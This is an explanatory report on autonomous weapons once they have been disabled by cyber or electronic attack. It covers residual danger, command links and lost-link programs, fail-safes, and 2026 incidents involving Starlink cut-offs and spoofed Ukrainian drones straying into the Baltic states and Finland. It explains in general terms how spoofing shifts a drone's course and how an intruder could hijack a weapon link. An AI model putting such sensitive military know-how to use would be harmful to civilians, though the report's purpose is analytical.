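# Autonomous weapons after a cyber attack: remaining danger, command links and fail-safes

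## What can remain dangerous when an autonomous weapon is disabled

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Some fly, float or drive, and others wait in one place. Nearly all recent ones depend on software, and many also need satellite navigation and a radio link to their owners, which gives an opponent ways to stop them without shooting at them. A cyber attack that disables an autonomous weapon sometimes removes the danger, but a drone that can no longer carry out its task may still have a live warhead, a running engine and a program that searches for targets, and somebody may be able to restart it.

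### Terms

States have talked about regulating these weapons for more than a decade. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with two more years of talks and no decision to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The parties are closer on a definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons, defines them as any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The UN's Group of Governmental Experts used nearly the same test in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

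These definitions depend on what a weapon can do, which is a problem when an attack has disabled it. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair told delegates shortly before the adoption that the definition depends on capability rather than design purpose. He was explaining why the group had rejected definitions based on purpose, and he did not discuss damaged weapons. Lundgren and Wood point out that rules for weapons that "can" select targets, strictly read, do not cover a weapon that has temporarily lost that ability. They would add "if properly functioning" to the definition so that a malfunction does not take a weapon outside it. That seems right, because a hacked drone may still carry a live warhead.

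The command link is the path by which people send orders to a weapon and receive reports from it. A cyber attack interferes with the weapon through its software, data or networks. An electronic attack uses radio signals to drown out a real signal (jamming) or replace it with a false one (spoofing). The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a false position signal ends up as bad data in a computer, but they differ in how long they last. Jamming stops when the jammer is switched off or the weapon flies out of its range, though the weapon may be lost by then. By contrast, a change to the software remains in place until someone finds and repairs it.

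A fail-safe is a mechanism that should bring a weapon to a harmless state when something fails, for example a timer that cuts the motor, but it cannot guarantee this. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, states that "no technology is fail-safe". This leaves a residual risk, which the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines for computer security as the risk that remains after security measures. For a weapon, it means the probability and scale of the harm that remain once the attack and all the protective measures have had their effect.

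### The same attack on different weapons

How much a cyber attack achieves depends first on who or what chooses the target. A remotely piloted drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, as Anews notes, so cutting the command link removes the person who aims it. A pre-programmed weapon, such as a one-way attack drone sent to fixed coordinates, follows its instructions without further contact, so a broken link may change nothing, though false navigation data can affect it greatly. A target-selecting weapon carries its own sensors and a description of what to attack. If its link is cut, it may continue its mission with no one able to call it off.

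The danger also depends on whether the weapon was designed to return. A one-way munition has a built-in warhead and normally ends its flight by exploding, although some models can return if they find no target. A reusable platform carries separate bombs or missiles and is meant to fly home. If an attack disables it, what remains is a larger machine, possibly with several munitions on board, and equipment that either side might want to reuse. A fully loaded Predator drone weighed about a tonne, so a falling one would endanger people below even if none of its missiles could explode.

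### Four sources of danger

The danger of an autonomous weapon comes from four places, and an attack can remove one of them while leaving the others alone.

- The explosive, which can go off whether or not the computer works.
- The moving vehicle, which has mass, speed and fuel, and has to come down or stop somewhere.
- The targeting software, which may go on matching sensor readings to a list of targets after the owner has lost contact.
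- Whoever can command the weapon: the owner, an intruder, or a person who later picks it up.

Calling an autonomous weapon "disabled" gives little indication of what danger remains. UNIDIR took its definition of failure from the 2012 edition of the American directive, which lists cyber attacks, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes. UNIDIR added that a failed system may still function "in a very altered way". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 edition repeats the list of causes. In official usage, failure therefore includes both a drone that falls out of the sky and one that keeps flying but does something else.

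Crossing the four sources with the possible outcomes of an attack gives six end states.

| End state | Explosive | Vehicle | Targeting software | Who can command it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Cannot detonate | Stopped | Dead | Nobody |
| Stopped but armed | Live | Stopped | Dead, or running on leftover power | Nobody, until someone reaches it |
| Moving off course | Live | Moving | Possibly running | Often nobody |
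| Still attacking | Live | Moving or waiting | Running | Nobody whose orders arrive |
| Under hostile control | Live | Moving or parked | Running for the intruder, or bypassed | The intruder |
| Restored by its owner | Live | Moving or parked | Running, perhaps with hidden changes | The owner, and perhaps the intruder too |

### One loitering munition, six endings

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. Israel's Harpy homes in on radar transmitters without a human choosing the target. The related Harop normally has an operator. According to approximate published figures, it weighs 135 kilograms loaded, carries a 23-kilogram warhead, can fly for six hours and has a top speed of 190 kilometres an hour. Suppose a munition of this size is searching for radars on its own when a cyber attack reaches it four hours after launch.

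In the best case, a disabled drone ends up inert. Its motor stops, its safe-and-arm device (the part of the fuze that keeps the explosive from detonating until set physical conditions are met) works, and it comes down in a field. It endangers people below for the few seconds it is falling. At full weight and top speed, it would hit with about 190 kilojoules, roughly the energy of a small car at 60 kilometres an hour. After the crash it is no longer dangerous, but nobody looking at it from twenty metres away can be sure of that.

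A weapon that has stopped but is still armed could come down in the same field and look exactly the same. If half the warhead's weight is explosive, it holds about 250 times the energy of the crash. It endangers anyone who comes near, including farmers, children, scrap collectors, the soldiers sent to recover it and the disposal team. The danger does not end when the fuel runs out, and can last for years, until someone clears the warhead or it goes off. If the sensors and fuze still have power, the wreck may behave like a landmine, which Lundgren and Wood count as autonomous under the standard definition. The rules may also change when the weapon lands. A scope clause from what appears to be an earlier edition of the American directive, excerpted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, excludes mines and unexploded ordnance.

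An attack that corrupts the drone's position data but leaves the engine running sends it off course, as in the drone diversions of 2026. With two hours of fuel left, it could fly at most about 380 kilometres in a straight line. This endangers people along a path that neither side chose, possibly in a country that has no part in the war. The flight ends when the fuel runs out or the drone hits something, but if the warhead has not exploded by then, the wreck is still armed.

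The attack may instead break only the command link, leaving the drone still attacking. For up to two hours, it endangers the radars it was sent to find, the crews beside them, and anything else its seeker matches to the target description. A weapon that waits on the ground with a power supply could stay in this condition much longer. The danger grows with time because circumstances change after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. With a working link, someone might notice the change and call off the strike. The experts' draft would have states limit how long such weapons operate, over what area, and how many times they may attack. When the link is broken, those limits protect people only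 if they are built into the weapon and survive the intrusion.

A hacked weapon may come under hostile control, which is the outcome people usually imagine. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 UNIDIR paper by Vignard, describes an intruder turning an autonomous weapon on civilians, critical infrastructure, or the forces that launched it and their allies. The paper presents this as a scenario and cites no actual case. For the munition in the example, the danger to its owner's side lasts as long as the remaining fuel, unless the intruder lands it intact. A captured reusable platform is worse, because its new owner can refuel and rearm it. Taking control of a weapon that is lying on the ground requires no computer skills, and the ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire and modify autonomous weapons made to attack people.

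Last, the owner may get the weapon back. The link returns, the software restarts and the munition resumes its search, endangering any radar crew who switched their set back on because they thought the drone was dead. The owner also has to work out whether the intruder has really gone. Vignard notes that an exploit can lie dormant in a weapon until someone triggers it, and that the Heartbleed flaw was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it. She also asks whether an owner could repair, recall or even shut down a loitering weapon that has only limited communications. If not, the owner of a "restored" weapon can communicate with it again but can't be sure it is clean until someone inspects it, which may never happen for a one-way munition in flight.

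One drone can pass through several of these six end states in an afternoon, so they are not always final. It can wander off course, crash with its warhead live and then be found and repaired. The attacker may see none of this. Often the attacker can see only that the drone has turned away or stopped transmitting, which is consistent with at least four of the six states.

### Is disabling the low-harm option?

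Intuitively, disabling an autonomous weapon through a cyber attack is safer than destroying it by force. Lundgren and Wood observe that cyber warfare carries no immediate risk of physical harm, whereas explosive attacks can put civilians in lethal danger at once. Shooting down a drone also creates falling debris, which sometimes lands on a town. A software flaw may be present in every weapon of the same type, as Vignard says, so a single intrusion might stop a whole fleet without killing anyone. States also treat switching off as a safety measure. The experts' draft calls for autonomous weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that self-destruct by blowing up, self-neutralise by making themselves inoperable, or self-deactivate by running out of something they need, such as battery power.

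The opposing view is that disabling a weapon only changes the form of the danger. Lundgren and Wood also provide an argument for this view. They write that the harm from electronic attack is equally real but indirect, coming through failures of navigation or identification, and that some cyber attacks are hard to control once they have begun. If a shared flaw makes a whole fleet fail at once, some drones may be inert, some may be lying armed in fields and some may still be searching for targets, with nobody able to say which are which. A longer-term worry is that, as Vignard mentions, some people take the threat of jamming as a reason to build weapons with more autonomy, which would leave more of them able to attack after their links go down.

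An attacker who disables an autonomous weapon has less control over the state it ends up in than an owner who deactivates it. The owner uses a shutdown method that the weapon's designers built and hopefully tested. The attacker may not know where the fail-safes are or whether the attack has broken them.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the timing of the attack is specified. The low-harm view is mostly right for a munition still in its launcher, with the motor off and the safe-and-arm device closed, because the most likely result is that it does not launch. Its owner can still repair it, which is a military problem for the attacker but no immediate danger to people nearby. Once the munition is in the air with a live warhead, an attack on its software does not remove the explosive, and the munition still has to come down somewhere.

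## The command link and what happens when it is lost

Once an armed munition is in the air, its owner can do little except send it orders over the command link. Nobody can take out its battery or check what its software is doing. If civilians turn up beside the target, the link is the only way to call off the strike. If an attack breaks the link, the munition has only the instructions it already had, and the danger depends largely on what its designers programmed it to do when the link is lost.

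### What the link carries

Five kinds of message travel over the link. An authorisation permits a strike. A remotely piloted drone needs one for each attack, but an autonomous weapon needs none after activation. A target update changes what the weapon searches for, for example by removing a captured radar from the list. Without updates, the weapon relies on increasingly outdated information. An abort order calls off an attack. A disarm order returns the warhead to a state in which it cannot detonate, though many fuzes cannot be disarmed once they have armed. The weapon also sends its owner status reports on its position, its fuel and what its sensors have found.

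The two directions of the link can fail separately. On 13 May 2009 an American MQ-1 Predator lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, and never came back to base. Four months later, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), nobody had found the aircraft or a crash site. When only the return link fails, an abort order may well reach the weapon, but the owner cannot tell whether it did. The owner can also lose only the outward link, and can then watch the weapon attack the wrong target but cannot stop it.

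Other protections often need the same link. Operators of the Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper could wipe the aircraft's data remotely, but Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) pointed out that this might not work if the link was dead. A remote disarm order also depends on the link, so the abort order and the disarm order are not two separate safeguards, because losing the link disables both.

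### How each kind of link fails

| Link | What usually cuts it | Can an abort order still arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Jamming, hills, distance | Yes, if the weapon leaves the jammed area and is still within radio range |
| Satellite | The network's operator, a damaged antenna, sometimes jamming | Only while the operator of the network lets it through |
| Relay network (other drones, aircraft or phone masts) | Loss of relays, blocked accounts, a network shutdown | Often, if another route exists |
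| Optical fibre | A snag, a break or a blade | Yes while the fibre is whole, never afterwards |

Direct radio has the shortest reach of the wireless links. The RQ-7 Shadow, a small American reconnaissance drone, has a radio range of about 130 kilometres, according to a manufacturer's figure reported by the military news site SOFREP. Jamming shortens this further. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer 5 kilometres from the weapon is about a hundred times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter 50 kilometres away. Defenders tend to put jammers near whatever they are protecting, so a radio link is most likely to fail in the last minutes before a strike, when the owner would have the most recent information about who is near the target.

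Optical fibre avoids jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries orders as light. Both armies in Ukraine use such drones over distances of roughly 10 to 20 kilometres, and sometimes more. If the fibre breaks, the operator loses the link for good and can't use it to recall the drone, whereas a jammed radio link may recover a minute later.

A relay network passes messages from one station to the next, and it can use someone else's equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) described a gap that nobody was closing: 4G modems with stolen SIM cards, which let Russian drones communicate over mobile phone networks. Shutting down the phone masts would cut this link, but it would also cut off local residents, including anyone trying to report an incoming drone.

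Satellite links reach furthest and resist most jamming. Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet network, let Russian operators steer drones in real time to targets 50 to 250 kilometres beyond the front line, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). But the company running a satellite network can switch the link off, a weakness that other links mostly lack. This happened to both sides in Ukraine in 2026.

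Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries. On 27 January a drone, reportedly controlled through Starlink, hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Within days SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a speed limit on all terminals, which affected Ukrainian drones too. Russian military bloggers wrote that terminals slowed down at 75 kilometres an hour and disconnected at 90, according to *Starlink спря интернета на руските дронове, Киев благодари на Илон Мъск* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced a whitelist of registered terminals. Military bloggers reported that Russian frontline troops had lost access by 4 February, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). The whitelist software took about a day to write, according to a source quoted by The Atlantic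 and relayed by the Ukrainian news site Babel.

The cut-off clearly disrupted communications, but its effect on the fighting is uncertain. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. However, The Insider notes that Russian forces averaged about 180 attacks a day over January and February, so much of the fall may simply reflect an unusually busy 1 February. A source in a Ukrainian unit described a large drop in Russian reconnaissance flights, while a Russian deputy defence minister said that drone operations had not suffered at all. An attack drone that was in flight when its terminal disconnected still carried its warhead and fuel, but its operator could no longer steer it.

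In mid-October, Ukraine's connections on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began dropping when terminals moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) explains that the drones could still fly but could lose contact with their operators. Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions before full service returned on 24 October, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). Reuters traced the order to the White House, while the Wall Street Journal traced it to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Both Musk and President Trump denied responsibility. An owner whose abort orders travel over someone else's satellites therefore depends on a third party to stop its own weapons, and may not know who decided to restrict the link.

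### How a weapon detects a lost link

A receiver that picks up no orders cannot detect whether the link has been cut or the owner has sent none. Engineers therefore have the ground station send a periodic signal, or heartbeat, whether or not it has orders to give.

Spacecraft use a simple version of this idea, the command-loss timer. The timer runs in the spacecraft's software and restarts with every command from Earth. If it runs out, the software responds as if the receiver were not working properly. It may switch to spare radio equipment or put the spacecraft into a safe condition until someone on the ground restores contact.

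Lost-link behaviour, which is what a weapon's program does when valid commands stop arriving, can follow the same pattern:

1. The ground station sends a short signal at regular intervals, for example once a second, and each valid signal restarts the timer.
2. If no valid signal arrives before the timer runs out, the program treats the link as lost.
3. The program checks a few conditions, such as the fuel left, the weapon's position and whether an attack has already begun.
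4. It starts a stored action: continue the mission, loiter, return, land or terminate the flight.

The comparison with spacecraft fails at the last step, when the vehicle suspends its work and waits. A spacecraft usually keeps coasting and endangers nobody, so its designers can let it wait for days, but an aircraft burns fuel while it waits and eventually has to come down.

A short timer limits how far a weapon flies after losing its link, but it also reacts to harmless interruptions. The loitering munition from the earlier example flies at up to 190 kilometres an hour, or about 53 metres a second. At that speed it covers roughly a kilometre before a 20-second timer runs out. With a five-minute timer it covers about 16 kilometres, and may find a target on the way. If the link randomly loses one heartbeat in ten, a program that waits for five missed heartbeats in a row will raise a false alarm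 about once in 30 hours of flight. False alarms would be more frequent in practice, because real interruptions come in blocks. During the October restrictions, The Indian Express reports, Ukrainian units had gaps of 10 to 20 seconds even at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. A five-second timer would have treated each of those gaps as a lost link.

Another gap, which matters more after a cyber attack than after jamming, is that the timer detects only silence. If an intruder can send signals that the receiver accepts as valid, the timer keeps restarting and the program never begins its lost-link action, even though the owner has lost all control. Cryptographic authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message, makes this much harder, as long as the keys are secret and the software that checks them is sound.

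### What each action leaves dangerous

The simplest response to a lost link is to continue the mission. For a weapon that searches for its own targets, this means entering the "still attacking" state. American policy forbids semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets when communications fail, but fully autonomous weapons are designed to work without further input.

Loitering means circling in one area until the link comes back. It is a reasonable response to a short interruption if the program also suspends attacks, but the warhead stays live and the fuel runs down. If the weapon is circling inside the jammed area, the link will not come back, so loitering only postpones the choice of what to do next.

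Returning to base moves the danger away from the enemy's side but brings some of it to the owner's. The munition flies over friendly troops with a live warhead, possibly towards a crew that cannot disarm it. It also needs enough fuel to get back, so a munition with six hours' endurance that has already flown for four can return only if its base is less than two hours away. Most importantly, it must be able to find its base, and an attacker who jams the command link may also be jamming satellite navigation.

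A drone that has landed is in the "stopped but armed" state unless something has made its warhead safe, and whoever reaches it first can take it. A reusable drone may land in good condition, which is useful to its owner if it comes down on the owner's side of the front.

Terminating the flight means cutting the engine, diving into the ground or setting off a self-destruct charge. This limits the spread of danger the most, because the weapon can neither wander off nor attack anything more. However, it still falls on whatever is below, and cutting the engine does not make the explosive safe. Military users also dislike this option because, if every lost link ends in a crash, an enemy can bring down expensive weapons with a cheap jammer.

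Designers can combine these responses. For example, a weapon might loiter for five minutes, fly home if the link is still down, and end its flight over open ground if it lacks the fuel to return. This limits the danger better than any single response, but each extra stage depends on more parts of the weapon still working, and a cyber attack may have affected some of them.

### Lost-link incidents

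Three American incidents show how these plans can go wrong. The published accounts attribute one to a software fault and none to an attack.

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so an F-15E pilot fired a Sidewinder missile at it and brought it down over a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside. There were no reports of civilian injuries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to shoot it down came only after every option for regaining control had failed. Military documents later released by WikiLeaks showed that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant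 MQ-9* (2010).

This was a good outcome, but it needed a fighter within reach, an empty landscape and enough time. Interception can also fail. In August 1956 American interceptors fired rockets at a runaway target drone over southern California but failed to bring it down, and it eventually crashed in the desert.

The MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, was meant to fly back to base if it lost its command link. On 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Maryland, its operators lost contact and it instead flew northwest into restricted airspace near Washington. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the operators regained control by moving to another ground station, and that the Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a user's mistake also contributed. The helicopter had flown about 37 kilometres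 off course. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that it was out of control for about 20 minutes, during which the North American air defence command and the aviation authority were alerted.

Here the fail-safe failed and the command link made up for it, the reverse of what the designers intended. This case is a fairly strong practical argument for having a second, separate way to reach a weapon.

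In early 2017, soldiers on a training exercise in Arizona launched an unarmed RQ-7 Shadow drone, which lost contact with its ground station almost immediately. According to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), losing communications with a drone is fairly common, and the software should have responded automatically. Instead, the 200-kilogram aircraft flew uncontrolled for more than five hours, as the aviation magazine Flying reported, and ended up in a tree in Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres away. If it flew straight, it would have left its 130-kilometre radio range after about 40 minutes, and no order from the launch site could have reached it after that.

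The Army searched near the launch site in Arizona and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated there, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. A hiker found it in Colorado nine days after it vanished. If it had carried a warhead, the warhead would have been in Colorado while teams searched in Arizona. Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, said in The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) that a soldier who got lost on the same exercise would not keep walking until he reached Colorado.

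These cases are not a reliable guide to how often lost-link programs fail, because a drone that loses contact and flies home as planned rarely makes the news, and there may be a great many such flights. The incidents show that the link and the automatic response can fail on the same flight, so the automatic response is not a guaranteed backup for the link.

### Recall or access

A designer might leave the link out because links often fail and cause a lot of trouble. An intruder can also try to get in through the receiver that accepts the owner's abort order, by imitating the owner or by exploiting a flaw in the software that reads the messages. Removing the receiver closes that route, but then nobody can call the weapon back.

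A strike in Ukraine appears to show this choice in practice. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation of the strike. Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone towards a specific petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). They believed its software chose the exact target once it got there. The target was probably a set of propane tanks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish report on the same investigation.

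The specialists found no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita notes that this alone does not prove the software chose the target, because a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need antennas either. An unencrypted computer module is better evidence. It contained terrain images and code which, in the experts' reading, showed that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. The newspaper's journalists also saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, both with small Nvidia computers inside. This evidence makes autonomous targeting likely, though most of the analysis comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian system if the findings hold up.

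According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the drones in this series of attacks emitted no radio signals, so defenders had no control channel to jam or take over. Without that channel, the Russian operators also could not stop the drone once it was on its way. They could not have reacted if more people had arrived at the petrol station, or if the software had picked out the wrong object.

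The argument for keeping a link is that in situations like that, a person who can see what is happening may be able to prevent a death. The owner's own troops could also be at risk. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. It leaves out automatic firing because of concerns about friendly fire, according to BBC News' *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The company says it could enable the feature but wants more experience first.

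Supporters of autonomy reply that this link may not work in practice. If jamming cuts it two kilometres from the target, the operator can neither aim the weapon nor call it off, and the army has paid for a safeguard that fails when it is most needed. Radio transmissions can also reveal the operator's position. Supporters therefore argue that a weapon that finishes its task alone is more useful than one that has lost its link, and no less safe.

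I think this is right about the last few seconds of an attack but much weaker for a long search. Jamming is usually local, so a weapon that circles for hours may spend most of that time where an order could reach it. Jamming is a reason to let a computer steer, which is different from letting it choose the target. Rzeczpospolita notes that in many existing drones the operator picks the target and the software takes over only for the final approach. If the link fails after that, perhaps half a minute passes between the last human decision and the impact, compared with up to two hours for the loitering munition.

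A simple calculation helps to separate the two risks. Let *a* be the share of missions in which something happens after launch that ought to stop the attack, and *r* the chance that an abort order arrives in time. Let *h* be the chance that an intruder takes control through the link, and *k* the harm of such a takeover relative to the harm of one attack that should have been stopped. Considering only these two risks, a link reduces expected harm when

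*a* × *r* > *h* × *k*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of missions ought to be stopped, half of all abort orders arrive, and a takeover is five times as harmful as a mistaken attack. The link is worth having if the chance of a takeover is below 0.2%. If jamming lets only 5% of abort orders arrive, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Heavy jamming therefore weakens the safety case for a link even if it doesn't help an intruder. The relative harm of a takeover, *k*, is the hardest value to guess, because an intruder can choose the worst available target and may be able to use the same flaw against a whole fleet.

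Some designs avoid the all-or-nothing choice, for example by letting people decide when a weapon becomes autonomous. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after a switch to "Terminator mode". A switch like this keeps a person involved until it is used. After that, people can recall the weapon only if its receiver stays on.

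A more promising option is a separate receiver that accepts only orders to stop. Rocket ranges use similar dedicated equipment, which can end a flight but cannot steer the rocket. An intruder who broke into such a receiver could make the owner lose the weapon, and might drop it on someone, but could not send it to a new target. The receiver must be able to cut the engine or block the fuze without going through the main computer. If it only passes the order to that computer, a compromised program can ignore the order, and a flaw in how the computer reads the message could give the intruder the wider access that the separate receiver was meant to prevent.

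## False navigation signals and armed drones that fly astray

A stop order helps only if somebody knows that a weapon is heading for the wrong place and can contact it. Many pre-programmed attack drones have no command link, but an opponent can still interfere with the satellite signals they use to calculate their position. From March 2026, Ukrainian drones sent against Russian targets repeatedly crossed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and some came down with live explosives. These flights are unusually good public evidence of what an armed drone does when its navigation goes wrong.

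### How a drone finds its position

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, let a receiver calculate its position from the travel time of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time, and the delay before the signal arrives gives the satellite's distance from the receiver. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to calculate three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are extremely faint when they arrive, so a fairly weak transmitter near the ground can drown them out.

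Inertial navigation needs no signal from outside. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and the software adds these up to estimate how far the drone has moved since launch. Unfortunately it adds up the errors as well. If an accelerometer is off by a constant amount *b*, the position error after a time *t* is roughly

½ × *b* × *t*²

A cheap sensor that misreads acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometres on a heading one degree off ends up about 17 kilometres off course.

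Designers usually combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors. The satellite receiver corrects the sensors' drift, and the sensors cover short gaps in the satellite signal. Some drones also compare camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, a method that satellite interference does not affect.

### What jamming and spoofing do to a flight

Russian transmitters both block and falsify satellite signals, according to Military Times, an American news site. The two methods send a drone astray in different ways.

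Jamming leaves the receiver with no position. The drone then navigates by its inertial sensors, and its position errors grow until it leaves the jammed area. A crosswind of 5 metres a second also pushes it 18 kilometres sideways in an hour, and a cheap navigation system may not detect this drift. The drone can end up almost anywhere around its route, and the person running the jammer has little control over where.

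Spoofing gives the receiver a position that looks normal but is false. Suppose the false signals place a drone 30 kilometres east of where it really is. The autopilot steers west to get back on the route, and stops correcting when the false position lies on the planned line. The drone is then 30 kilometres west of it. If *p* is the planned position and *d* is the false shift, the drone really flies at

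*p* − *d*

A drone misled by false navigation signals can follow every turn of its route and dive on what its software treats as the target, but in the wrong place. Comparing the signals with the drone's inertial sensors can expose a sudden jump of 30 kilometres, since no drone moves that far in a second. A shift that builds up slowly is harder to tell from the sensors' ordinary drift.

Neither jamming nor spoofing affects the engine, the fuel or the explosive. The safe-and-arm device usually responds to physical conditions such as acceleration at launch or time in flight, which are the same on a false course as on the right one. The lost-link behaviour described earlier does not start, because the command link still works even when the drone's position is wrong or unknown. A designer could make the warhead arm only near the target coordinates. This would help against jamming if the fuze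 stays safe whenever the position is uncertain, but it could make spoofing more dangerous, because the warhead could arm over a town that false signals make appear to be at those coordinates.

### The diversions of 2026

At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March, a drone flew out of Russia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in north-eastern Estonia. The station is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times reports that the strike injured nobody and did not affect the plant's output. Estonia's internal security service confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian, and the commander of the armed forces said with "fairly high confidence" that it had carried explosives. About an hour earlier, another drone had detonated in the Krāslava region of Latvia, roughly ten minutes after radar detected it. A third had come down in Lithuania on the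 Monday night.

The Finnish cases give the clearest evidence about the explosives because investigators could examine all the drones. Three came down in late March, near Kouvola, at Luumäki and on the ice of a lake at Parikkala, and a fourth turned up in Iitti in April. All four contained "some kilos of explosives", a senior police investigator said in Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), a Finnish news report. One exploded when it hit trees. The other three came down without exploding, and the authorities destroyed them in controlled detonations. With only four cases, the share of stray armed drones that come down without exploding could be anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

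The first identification was also wrong. In their initial statement about the unexploded warhead near Kouvola, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, police said the drone was an AN-196, a large Ukrainian strike drone. It was a cheap decoy about half that size, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026). A fighter pilot flying fast and low had misjudged its dimensions against the trees. Finnish police later called the model "Vendetta". Ukraine uses such decoys to make Russia waste expensive missiles, but this one carried enough explosive to kill somebody who picked it up, so neither the shape of a wreck nor the word "decoy" is a reliable sign that it is safe.

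On 7 May two drones came out of Russian airspace and hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres inside Latvia. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that they damaged four empty tanks and left about 30 square metres smouldering. Nobody was hurt. Höller judges that the lack of deaths from stray Ukrainian drones up to then was mostly luck, which seems fair, since the fire stayed small only because the tanks were empty. It is a little odd that drones from a campaign against Russian energy sites strayed into another country and hit a fuel depot there. Software that recognises storage tanks, a site near the false coordinates, or chance would explain it, but Höller mentions no evidence for any of these.

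On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO training flight shot down a drone over southern Estonia with a single missile. Estonian forces had been tracking the drone before it crossed the border, and the military reported Russian GPS spoofing and jamming at the time, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (2026) reports that Latvia announced its own shoot-down in June and called it a "result of Russian electronic warfare".

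Shooting down a stray drone can be difficult to do safely. Latvian officials first said they did not shoot down the Rēzekne drones because they could not guarantee the safety of people below. When two more Ukrainian drones entered Finland in May, Finnish fighters and helicopters followed them but held fire because the Russian border was close, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*. Estonia's commander gave a similar reason after Auvere. The owner of a stray weapon may therefore depend on a neighbouring country to stop it, even when that country has good reasons not to fire.

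The disruption spread well beyond the places where drones fell. Helsinki's airport closed for three hours on 15 May because of suspected drones that nobody found. In Latvia, the defence minister lost his job over the Rēzekne strike, and the government fell within days.

### Estonia's count

In December 2026, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, published figures showing that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace that year, on 12 different days, and that six had fallen on Estonian territory (public broadcaster ERR, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026).

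| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Auvere | One drone hit the power station chimney |
| 31 March | Lake Peipus and Hammaste | Two drones crashed |
| 19 May | Põltsamaa | A fighter shot down one drone |
| 3 June | Rõuge | Someone found one drone |
| 24 August | Aakre | Someone found debris; the crash date is unknown |

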